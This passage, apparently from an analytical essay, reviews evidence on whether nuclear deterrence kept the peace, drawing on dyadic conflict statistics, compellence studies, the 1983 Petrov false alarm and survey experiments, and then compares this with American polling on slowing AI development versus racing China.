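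Europe's leaders had gone to war on this scale twice in thirty years, which weakens the comparison. The First World War was a terrible memory too, yet the peace after it lasted only two decades. Mueller's answer was that almost everyone in Europe except Hitler had learned from it by 1939. If so, the fear of conventional war does not prevent war when one powerful leader does not share it. Waltz thought nuclear weapons would frighten even that kind of leader.

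Documents released since 1989 support part of Mueller's case. A Warsaw Pact plan from 1964 would have sent Czechoslovak troops into eastern France in little more than a week, but it assumed that NATO had attacked first. In the archives opened so far, historians have found no Soviet plan for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe. But the officers who drew up Warsaw Pact plans already faced American nuclear weapons, so the plans cannot show what Moscow would have done without those weapons.

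The long peace may also have harmed people outside Europe. *Deterrence Without Peace* argues that nuclear weapons raised the level of violence that governments would tolerate short of nuclear war, so the great powers fought longer and bloodier wars through other countries. It compares the Spanish Civil War, before the bomb, with the Korean War and a later conflict. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the Spanish war was also very violent. Still, millions of Koreans and Vietnamese died during the long peace. Their deaths are a serious moral objection to calling the weapons a success, but they would not have made a voter in Hamburg feel less protected.

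### Public opinion and the nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain why nuclear states accepted stalemate or defeat in wars against enemies without nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in History News Network's *What Has Prevented Nuclear War?* that public hatred of nuclear war held leaders back. American troops twice came close to defeat in Korea, when the Soviet Union had no effective way to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Paul Nitze, a senior State Department planner, thought the bomb would probably work militarily but would "arouse the peoples of Asia against us", and Truman did not use it.

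Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to destroy the taboo on the bomb in 1953, but in May 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that world opinion was still not ready for its general use. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson, said nuclear weapons were ruled out in Vietnam because using them would have caused an uproar abroad and, more importantly, at home, rather than because of fear of Soviet or Chinese retaliation.

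The council minutes are good evidence, because Dulles was speaking in private to colleagues who wanted the opposite. Bundy's later recollections are weaker evidence, since former officials have an interest in seeming humane. Truman had other reasons for restraint, including a small stockpile that his generals wanted to keep for a war in Europe.

Wittner's explanation may be correct for Korea and Vietnam, but it has little bearing on the protection that Western governments promised. Those governments claimed that nuclear weapons kept the Soviet army out, and Soviet leaders had little to fear from Soviet voters. Wittner also asks why, if nuclear weapons prevent nuclear war, nuclear powers worry about other countries getting them. But a government can consistently believe that its own weapons prevent war and that a neighbour's would make war more likely.

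If Wittner is right, campaigners provided some of the safety that governments credited to the bomb. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald similarly argues that the anti-nuclear movement and governments without nuclear weapons helped to create a "nuclear taboo", a norm against using the weapons first. Joshua Schwartz, another political scientist, replied in 2024 that the taboo is a myth. Leaders have seriously considered using nuclear weapons several times, and polls in several countries have found majorities or near-majorities willing to support their use in some circumstances. Leaders who considered using the weapons might still have held back because they expected an outcry, even if they misjudged the public. But no nuclear state has yet had to choose between using its weapons and being destroyed, so nobody knows how strong the taboo is.

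### Comparing pairs of states

Because there was only one Cold War to study, statisticians have tried comparing many pairs of countries. They usually treat each pair in each year as one observation, such as Britain and France in 1975. They record whether the two countries fought that year and how many of them had nuclear weapons. They then use a regression to estimate how the chance of war changes with nuclear weapons when other influences, such as distance and military strength, stay the same.

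In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) applied this approach to all pairs of states. He found that war was far less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but more likely when only one did. Pairs of nuclear states also seemed to take more risks in minor disputes. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, in which states that feel safe from nuclear war may feel freer to fight on a smaller scale.

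His result implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. No historical record could support a number that large. If two ordinary rivals had a 1 in 1,000 chance of war each year, two nuclear rivals would have about a 1 in 2.7 billion chance, and the 36 pairs that today's nine nuclear states can form would fight roughly one war every 75 million years.

Bell and Miller (2013) reran Rauchhaus's analysis with his own data and code and traced the number to a computational error. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they used methods they considered more appropriate and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. They suggested other reasons why nuclear states seldom fight each other, including that most do not share a border and that a war between great powers would be very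 destructive even without nuclear weapons. They also found little sign of the stability-instability paradox once they accounted for how often each pair had fought before.

"Not significantly less likely" means that chance alone could plausibly have produced the difference in the data, which can easily happen when wars are rare and there are few pairs of nuclear-armed states. The weapons may still have had an effect. Bell and Miller allow that they may deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest, the kind most people in Western Europe feared.

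Both studies also compared nuclear rivals with pairs of countries that would never have fought anyway. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, point out that this method gives a pair like Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan. The table gives their averages for 1954 to 2010, on a scale where 0 means no military dispute.

| Nuclear states in the pair | Number of pairs | Pair-years | Average level of conflict |
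|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Violence is much more common between nuclear-armed states than between other states, probably because countries with dangerous enemies build nuclear weapons, not because the weapons make them more violent. Pairs of nuclear-armed states also differ greatly, and 25 of the 44 had no military disputes at all. These include Britain and France, whose peace has little to do with fear of each other's missiles.

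Bailo and Goldsmith therefore studied three rivalries separately, using a method called synthetic control. For India and Pakistan, they built a weighted average of other hostile pairs' records that closely matched the two countries' conflicts before 1990, by which time both had the bomb. They then used the same average for later years to estimate what would have happened without the bomb. India and Pakistan fought more than estimated, while China and India fought less. For North Korea and the United States they found no clear increase, though they had few years of data. They could not test the United States and the Soviet Union this way because their data begin after both had the bomb.

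### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, near Kargil, and more than 1,000 people died. India drove them back without crossing the line. Some theorists think nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan, the weaker side, to start the fighting by making it too dangerous for India to respond with its full strength.

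Nuclear weapons may also have kept the Kargil war small. *Restraining Kargil* (Gerchicoff, 2013) argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why it did not become a full-scale war. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly agrees, because an election and an angry public gave India's government reasons to escalate, and it had few scruples about using force. However, V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, said that India held back mainly out of concern for world opinion. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the evidence can settle the question. In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days and again stopped well short of full-scale war, an outcome that both sides of the debate can explain.

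### Whether nuclear states face fewer attacks

*Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence, though the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's work, also found a robust deterrent effect. It questioned pooling very different pairs of states and, using other methods, found that nuclear states were less likely to become targets in military disputes. It gave less support to Bell and Miller's finding that nuclear weapons lead their owners to start more disputes.

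These are the best statistical results for the security benefit, but they are averages with striking exceptions. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 despite having good reason to suspect that it had nuclear weapons. Argentina invaded the British Falklands in 1982, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024. None of these attackers was trying to conquer a nuclear state's homeland. They evidently judged that the other side would not use nuclear weapons over a smaller loss, and so far such judgments have been right. The pattern suggests that nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than its distant territories or its borders.

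An ally under the nuclear umbrella falls between a state with its own nuclear weapons and a state with no nuclear protection. Soviet leaders had to judge whether the United States would risk New York to defend Hamburg. Studies of nuclear states' own safety are therefore stronger evidence that deterrence protected Americans and Britons than that it protected West Germans.

### Blackmail

The evidence that nuclear weapons protect against blackmail is weaker, partly because nuclear states seem to be poor at blackmail. In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann study compellent threats, which demand that another state change its behaviour or give something up. Sechser had collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state backed such a demand with a threat of military force. Some threats came from several states at once, so the cases include 242 pairs of challenger and target. The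 challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs.

Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. Being the only side with nuclear weapons did not help either, as such challengers succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 33% for all others.

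This simple comparison could mislead if nuclear states tended to make harder demands. A regression therefore adjusted for the balance of conventional forces, the importance of the issue and other differences between the cases. The estimated success rate was 29% for nuclear challengers and 41% for others, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither the size of the arsenal nor a looser definition of success made a clear difference. The estimated success rate was 40% when neither side had nuclear weapons and 24% when only the challenger had them.

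Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that a nuclear weapon cannot seize a disputed city intact or free a hostage, and that using one to win a minor dispute would turn much of the world against the attacker. A threat to use one in self-defence is much easier to believe. The United States could not frighten North Korea into returning the captured spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran into releasing American embassy staff in 1979, though neither country had nuclear weapons.

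The main objection is that a frightened government may give way before anyone threatens it, so the most successful blackmail would never appear in a list of threats. To address this, the study used a second model that estimated together whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work. The results were much the same, though the model could only estimate the unrecorded cases. Nuclear states' demands were also less often about territory or leadership than other states' were (51% compared with 72%), so harder demands do not seem to explain the failures.

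Some of the recorded cases are also poor tests. Six of the failures were South African threats in the 1980s, when South Africa kept its few bombs secret, so the targets could hardly have feared them. Leaving these out would raise the success rate of nuclear challengers only to 22% or 23%. A more important problem for the British debate is that many targets without nuclear weapons had a nuclear protector. North Korea was an ally of the Soviet Union, whereas a Britain that disarmed and left NATO would have had no such ally. The failed Soviet threats were against Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and China, none of which was in NATO.

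The evidence that nuclear superiority wins crises is not firm either. Matthew Kroenig argued in 2013 that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to prevail when two nuclear states confront each other. Higgins, in *Survivability not Superiority*, recalculated the uncertainty in that estimate and found that the effect was no longer statistically significant. Having an arsenal that could survive an attack seemed to matter more than having a larger one, but this finding is tentative because nuclear crises are so rare.

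In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at a nuclear rocket attack on Britain and France. Both countries soon stopped fighting, but most historians attribute this much more to American pressure. Politicians who warned of Soviet blackmail after 1957 could cite Bulganin's letters, but the letters had probably not worked. On the evidence now available, campaigners could reasonably have argued that a disarmed country faced less danger of blackmail than ministers claimed, though they had a harder case to make about the danger of attack.

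### Near-accidents and luck

Even if nuclear weapons did prevent a war, they also created a danger of starting one by mistake. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, sirens went off in a Soviet command bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was monitoring satellites designed to detect the heat of missile launches from American bases. The computer reported one launch and rated the warning as highly reliable. Within minutes, it reported four more launches.

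Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. If it was, the Soviet leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to fire back before the missiles landed. It was a bad time for a false alarm, because Soviet fighters had shot down the Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and the first Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany within two months.

Petrov reported a malfunction. He explained years later that he did not think the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had more than a thousand. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Still, he put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50 percent, and he had to wait until the missiles would have arrived to learn whether he was right. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused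 the false alarm. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date, and the public heard nothing about the incident until the 1990s.

We don't know how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his commanders might well have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. Defenders of deterrence can say that he behaved as their theory predicts, since both sides had strong reasons to be careful. But he relied on his own judgement of what an American attack would look like. If the faulty system had shown two hundred missiles instead of five, he would have lost his best reason to doubt it.

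The absence of a nuclear war does not show that the risk was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one. At 0.2% a year, which is about the 2% a decade that the citizen in the earlier model assumed, the chance would have been 86%. Both rates are consistent with what happened, but the danger to that citizen is about five times as great at 1% a year as at 0.2%.

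Some recent theorists think the protection and the danger cannot be fully separated. Avey (2023) reviewed four books that question the "nuclear revolution", the idea that rivals that can destroy each other are secure and no longer need to compete. The superpowers went on competing at great expense long after each could destroy the other. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 study, tries to explain why the nuclear peace has been so costly. It starts from the view that leaders avoid even conventional wars with nuclear rivals because any fighting could escalate to nuclear war.

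Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. If this is right, people in Western Europe were safer from invasion partly because a crisis might have ended in a nuclear war that nobody intended. The risk of accidents that campaigners warned about may therefore have contributed to the security that governments promised, and reducing that risk could have weakened the protection against invasion.

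## Survey experiments: whether arguments change support

Polls seldom show what changed people's minds. If support for disarmament falls after a minister's speech, the cause may be the speech or something else in the news. Survey experiments can separate the two. Researchers divide people into groups at random, give each group different information and ask everyone the same question. Because the groups are random, they should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the information must have caused the difference.

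### Objections to the nuclear ban treaty

Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested the security argument by asking 1,219 Americans whether the United States should join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. One group answered without reading any objection, and three groups first read reasons their government had given for opposing the treaty. The security group read that the government did not want to eliminate weapons that could protect the country against other nuclear powers. The institutions group read that the treaty had weak enforcement and verification, and the norms group read that it could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. A fifth group read only a "group cue" suggesting that people like themselves opposed the treaty.

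Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis with the original data, found no serious errors and added separate results for men and women. The table shows by how many percentage points each message reduced support for joining.

| What people read | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security objection | -17.0 | -7.5 | -27.6 |
| Institutions objection | -19.1 | -17.1 | -21.9 |
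| Norms objection | -8.4 | +2.9 | -20.0 |
| Group cue | -10.4 | -4.2 | -17.6 |

Among people who read none of these messages, 72% of women and 58% of men wanted to join, or about 65% overall. The security objection reduced support to slightly less than half. Given the size of the groups, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 26 percentage points.

The security argument may account for only part of the 17-point drop. People in the norms group also learned that their government opposed the treaty, and their support fell by 8.4 points. If government disapproval lowers support by about that much whatever reason is given, the security argument lowered it by roughly another 9 points. But the norms argument may itself have persuaded some people, so the security argument probably lowered support by between 9 and 17 points.

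The institutions objection reduced support at least as much as the security objection did. It resembles the old complaint that nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was keeping its word, which is also a worry about security. Republicans responded most to the security objection and Democrats to the institutions one, so a government that used both could probably persuade more people than one that used either alone.

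Women responded more strongly than men to the security objection, by about 20 points, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. But women also started with more support to lose. Daarstad and colleagues treat the rise in men's support after the norms objection as meaningful, but it was only 2.9 points, well within the margin of error. The original study had not examined gender, and researchers who search finished data for differences between groups will sometimes find one by chance.

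Herzog and colleagues found that none of the messages did much to change people's existing opposition to nuclear arms. The objections did persuade Americans that their country should stay out of a treaty.

It is surprising that about 65% supported joining in the first place, since in 1999 only about 20% of Americans would have eliminated the arsenal even if Russia made the same cuts. Perhaps people assumed that everyone would obey a treaty that 122 countries had voted for. If so, they had not considered that other countries would still have nuclear weapons until they met the security objection. Few people in Britain or West Germany can have been unaware of this by 1983. The experiment probably shows how people respond when they first meet the security argument, and support for disarming alone may have been so low in the Cold War partly because most people had met it long before.

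### The same arguments in Japan

Japan relies on the American nuclear umbrella, so joining the treaty banning nuclear weapons would mean giving up an ally's protection. In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020) surveyed 1,333 Japanese people in August 2019 and showed some of them objections that the Japanese government had made to the treaty. One group read the security objection, that the treaty might undermine the umbrella.

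In the group that read no objection, 75% wanted Japan to join the treaty, 17.7% were opposed and 7.3% were undecided. Support in every other group was between 72% and 75%. Even falsely telling participants that 74% of people who had answered like them opposed the treaty had no clear effect. With about 265 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a fall of several points, but they would have detected one as large as the American fall.

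The obvious explanation is Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The survey began on the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, when the subject is in the news, so the 75% may be somewhat high. A poll by the broadcaster NHK found 66%. But the belief does not depend on the anniversary or on feeling safe, since in 2017 about 69% of Japanese people wanted their country to stay non-nuclear even if North Korea kept its weapons. The Japanese had also argued about these questions for decades, and people who have already rejected an objection are unlikely to change their minds when they read it again.

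Baron and colleagues conclude that the Japanese government cannot turn the public against the treaty. That goes further than their evidence, because a paragraph in an online survey is a much weaker influence than a long government campaign or a military crisis. The government also may not have needed to persuade anyone. Among supporters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party, 72% wanted to join the treaty even though their party refused to sign it. They evidently supported the party for other reasons, like the Americans who favoured the Freeze but voted for Reagan.

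### Using the weapons and owning them

Much of the experimental work on nuclear weapons measures when people would support using them. That differs from support for owning them, since people who believe in deterrence want their country to have the weapons so that nobody ever uses them.

For *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* (2019), Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells asked Americans in 2018 to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an enemy's nuclear weapons facility. Among people who read nothing about the effects, 22% chose the nuclear strike, compared with 14% of those who first read what both kinds of strike would do to civilians. If the president had ordered a nuclear strike, 67% of people without the information would have approved, compared with 35% of those with it.

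This 32-point fall is nearly twice the effect of the security objection to the ban treaty. It offers some encouragement to campaigners, who have always described what the bomb does to people. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) recommends vivid descriptions to groups working for abolition. But Koch and Wells did not ask whether the United States should give up its weapons. Someone who has read about burns and radiation may oppose ever using nuclear weapons first and still believe that nothing else would deter an enemy as well.

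Many Americans probably would approve of a president's nuclear strike and also want the United States to join a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. If the people Koch and Wells surveyed resembled those Herzog and colleagues surveyed, at least 32% of the public would hold both attitudes. These people hold neither the campaigners' view nor the government's, and a message about the treaty and another about civilian deaths could move them in opposite directions.

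In a second experiment, Koch and Wells varied the risk that the enemy would strike back with nuclear weapons, and people were less willing to attack when they read about that risk. Defenders of deterrence say the threat of retaliation restrains governments, and they could cite this result as evidence that it restrains ordinary people too. The evidence is only suggestive, because people taking a survey face no real risk of retaliation.

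Other experiments confirm that attitudes to using nuclear weapons depend heavily on circumstances. In *Atomic Aversion*, Americans showed only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and their willingness to use them depended largely on how militarily useful they were. Lawfare reports 37% to 54% support for nuclear strikes in another set of scenarios, where none of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. More recently, Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of an option to see how much each one matters. Americans preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. The type of weapon also mattered when casualties and effectiveness were the same.

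In Japan, attitudes to using nuclear weapons and to being protected by them seem more consistent. In a 2018 experiment that Baron and colleagues cite, 85% of respondents would not have supported American nuclear use against North Korea even after a North Korean nuclear attack on Japan. People who do not want their protector to retaliate have little to lose by leaving the nuclear umbrella, which may be another reason the security objection failed there.

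### The race argument and AI

Opponents of limits on AI often use the race argument, that a country must not slow down because a rival would gain a dangerous lead. Experiments on this argument seem much scarcer than experiments on nuclear weapons. One of the most direct dates from June 2018, when the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), a research group then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that leading analysts thought the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. One group then read a short news article in which a senior security official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Two other groups read articles warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other the physicist Stephen Hawking.

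People then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the race. The other was to work hard to co-operate with China, even if the US lost some advantages. The Center's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the stay-ahead article made little difference to either answer. The Musk article lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, though it is unclear from the text whether this means percentage points. The Hawking article contained much the same warning but had no clear effect, so perhaps Musk's name or some detail of the wording mattered more than the argument.

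The race argument had a much smaller measured effect than the security objection to the ban treaty, but the experiment measured only what the official's advice added to news of an arms race with China. The group that read no article had also just read that news, so the experiment cannot show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned China. The questions were also about military spending and co-operation, and someone might want both an American lead in weapons and strict rules for companies. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers on one were almost unrelated to their answers on the other.

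America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, looked for a larger effect by asking people the same question twice. After considering the threat of China leading the world in AI, 33% wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group calls "a 14% increase". The figure began at 19% if that means 14 percentage points, or at about 29% if it means a relative increase of 14%. The survey had no comparison group. People who are asked a question again right after a worrying statement about China can guess that the statement is meant to change their answer, and some will adjust it to fit.

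Two experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, tried to raise support for international co-operation on advanced AI. In one, participants imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither experiment changed attitudes significantly, but with so few participants, only a very large effect would have been detectable. In ordinary polls, voters often accept the risk of losing the lead in AI, as Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. However, these polls do not measure how many more voters would favour strict rules if nobody mentioned that risk.

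### Promised benefits

The other common argument against restraint is that people would lose AI's benefits. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's effect on the environment with 2,142 Americans. Favourable messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies, while unfavourable ones increased support for regulation. A cleaner environment is a public good, like defence, so the promise of a public good can weaken support for restraining AI even when it doesn't involve a foreign enemy.

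An experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024 tested a broader promise and found a different result. Some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and schools. They became more favourable to developing AI but no less favourable to federal regulation. Participants who read a matching article about the risks rated regulation 0.21 points more important on a 1-to-7 scale. Perhaps the first group thought regulation would let them have the benefits safely. They could not have thought the same of a pause, because it would delay the benefits, so an experiment about a pause might well find a larger effect.

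Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) have run a much larger test, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, to investigate why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. They focus on what people know about AI and automation and how they expect the technology to affect the economy. Beliefs about AI's benefits may also affect attitudes to its military uses. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, seeing more benefits in AI was the strongest predictor of support for military AI. Europeans who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. Both findings are correlations, so they may reflect a general liking for technology or for strong defence. The American surveys of the 1990s found a similar link for nuclear weapons.

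### Whether a rival's promise would restore support

None of the experiments described above measured whether a promise from the rival would win back supporters lost to a security argument. The nearest evidence is the institutions objection, that the ban treaty has weak enforcement and verification, which lowered support by 19 points. People evidently care whether others will keep an agreement. But stronger inspections would not necessarily win back the same 19 points, since someone who has begun to doubt a treaty may find new reasons to stay out of it.

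A rival's promise alone might not do much to win public support. When the Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests in 1958, most Americans were not persuaded that the United States should stop too. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

Researchers could test this fairly easily with four groups. The first would answer a question about pausing AI without reading any message, and the second would first read that China might take the lead. The third would also read that China had agreed to the same pause, and the fourth would also read that inspectors could check on it. Suppose the warning about China lowered support by 17 points, as the security objection did, and China's agreement restored half of that. Researchers would need about 540 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting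 the recovery, more than twice as many as Herzog and colleagues had. They could also use a conjoint experiment, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did to compare features of AI regulation in seven countries, including the United States and China. Participation by a rival could be one such feature.

Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would differ from a political campaign, because people typically read one short text and answer within minutes, without hearing a rebuttal. The effect may fade within a week, or disappear once they hear the other side, as some of the support for the Freeze may have done in California. Repetition can also make an argument more persuasive. Western publics heard the case for deterrence for decades, and Soviet tanks in Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan seemed to confirm it.

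## Surveys on AI: danger, rivalry with China and personal benefit

By 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults interviewed by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research between 24 and 28 September held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In an Economist/YouGov poll taken around 1 June, 65% said "too quickly" and 1% "too slowly" (YouGov 2026). Campaigners for restraint therefore start with an audience that already agrees with them about the pace. It is harder to tell what that audience would give up to slow AI down, because people's answers depend heavily on what pollsters say they would lose.

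### How dangerous people think AI is

In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. In other polls, far fewer people called the risk high or extinction likely. Between 9 and 13 October, Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post about several risks, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought extinction likely, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

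These results are compatible, because people can think a danger is a real possibility but unlikely. The citizen in the earlier model, who put the chance of nuclear war at 2% over ten years, could have answered yes in the Politico poll and no in the other two. Campaigners who quote the 63% figure may be counting many people who think the danger is remote.

People who fear AI also seldom rank it among the issues they care about most. In Jain's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% thought AI would probably end humanity but left it off their list, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold 2026) reports another September poll, conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress. Half of the 1,502 registered voters polled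 said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last of 13 issues they cared about.

Voters rate AI as much more urgent when a pollster asks about it alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 40% of voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said very urgent. Similarly, Americans in the early 1980s gave alarming odds of nuclear war but rarely acted on them.

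### Choosing between caution and speed

Pollsters have often tested the race argument by asking people to choose between a careful approach and a fast one. The table compares four such questions, using results from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Fox News, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Gallup ran the second poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology.

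| Poll | Careful choice | Fast choice | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Companies get AI right, even if progress is slower | Companies advance quickly, despite mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Government keeps rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | AI develops as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, 12-15 December 2025 (1,001 registered voters) | Careful development, to manage risks to the US | Rapid advance, to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
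| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September 2026 (1,277 adults) | Safe and responsible development | Staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |

Mentioning a rival seems to have made little difference. About a fifth to a quarter of people chose speed in the two polls that offered a lead over other countries, and 23% chose it in the Axios Harris poll, which offered only faster progress. Gallup's figure is lower, probably because its fast choice meant cutting safety rules and 11% said they were unsure. The comparison is rough, since the polls surveyed different groups and Axios Harris asked about companies rather than the country. But if fear of China were a strong reason for haste, more voters should have chosen speed when Fox's question mentioned China.

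But all four questions made caution easy to choose. Few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose safe and responsible development. Respondents were also never told outright that America would fall behind if it was careful, so they could choose caution and assume that the country would keep its lead anyway.

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between moving as fast as possible to be first and "taking a careful controlled approach". It described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach. The question's wording made caution easier to choose, because even a voter who cared only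 about national security could prefer it.

Politico's September poll is more informative because one of its questions mentioned the possibility of falling behind. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to take that risk by slowing down to reduce the danger from AI. In the same poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing, so the clear lead for a pause disappeared when people had to consider losing ground. In terms of the earlier model, the question about slowing down made people consider that restraint would raise r, the chance of foreign domination, which respondents to the polls in the table were free to ignore.

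In the CBS News poll of 2,051 adults on 16-18 September, most said the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. Yet respondents also preferred to slow AI development down, and very few wanted to stop it altogether (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The two wishes are compatible if the United States has a comfortable lead or if China also slows down.

Few Americans think their country has such a lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and a third were not sure. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup finding that only 15% were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten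 years. Many of the people who told CBS that America should slow down and also outpace China had therefore probably not worked out how it could do both.

Gallup's respondents gave a similar pair of answers. Eighty percent would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have said both. Holding both views is easier to defend here, since a country can lose some speed to safety rules and still be ahead, but the answers don't show which one respondents would give up first.

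A belief that China is ahead could also weaken or strengthen the race argument. Some people may conclude that the United States has no lead to lose. Others may oppose a pause until it catches up, just as Reagan opposed a nuclear freeze on the grounds that it would preserve a Soviet advantage.

### How much people care about the lead

When people rate several goals separately, competing with China ranks fairly low. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Pew Research Center similarly found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead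 the world in AI, while 34% called it somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important.

Voters expressed more worry about China in response to a different question from TechNet, which represents technology companies and wants one national AI policy in place of separate state rules. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), of 1,978 registered voters on 22-24 November, found that 69% would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the race on AI. Respondents had to imagine losing but did not have to weigh that concern against others, so many of them could still rank China below jobs or human control.

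Older Americans and Republicans attach more importance to the lead. Pew Research Center found that 56% of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30, as did 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Older New Zealanders were also keener than younger ones to keep the American alliance in 1985. Perhaps people who have lived through a long contest with a hostile power take the next one more seriously, though older Americans are also more often Republican.

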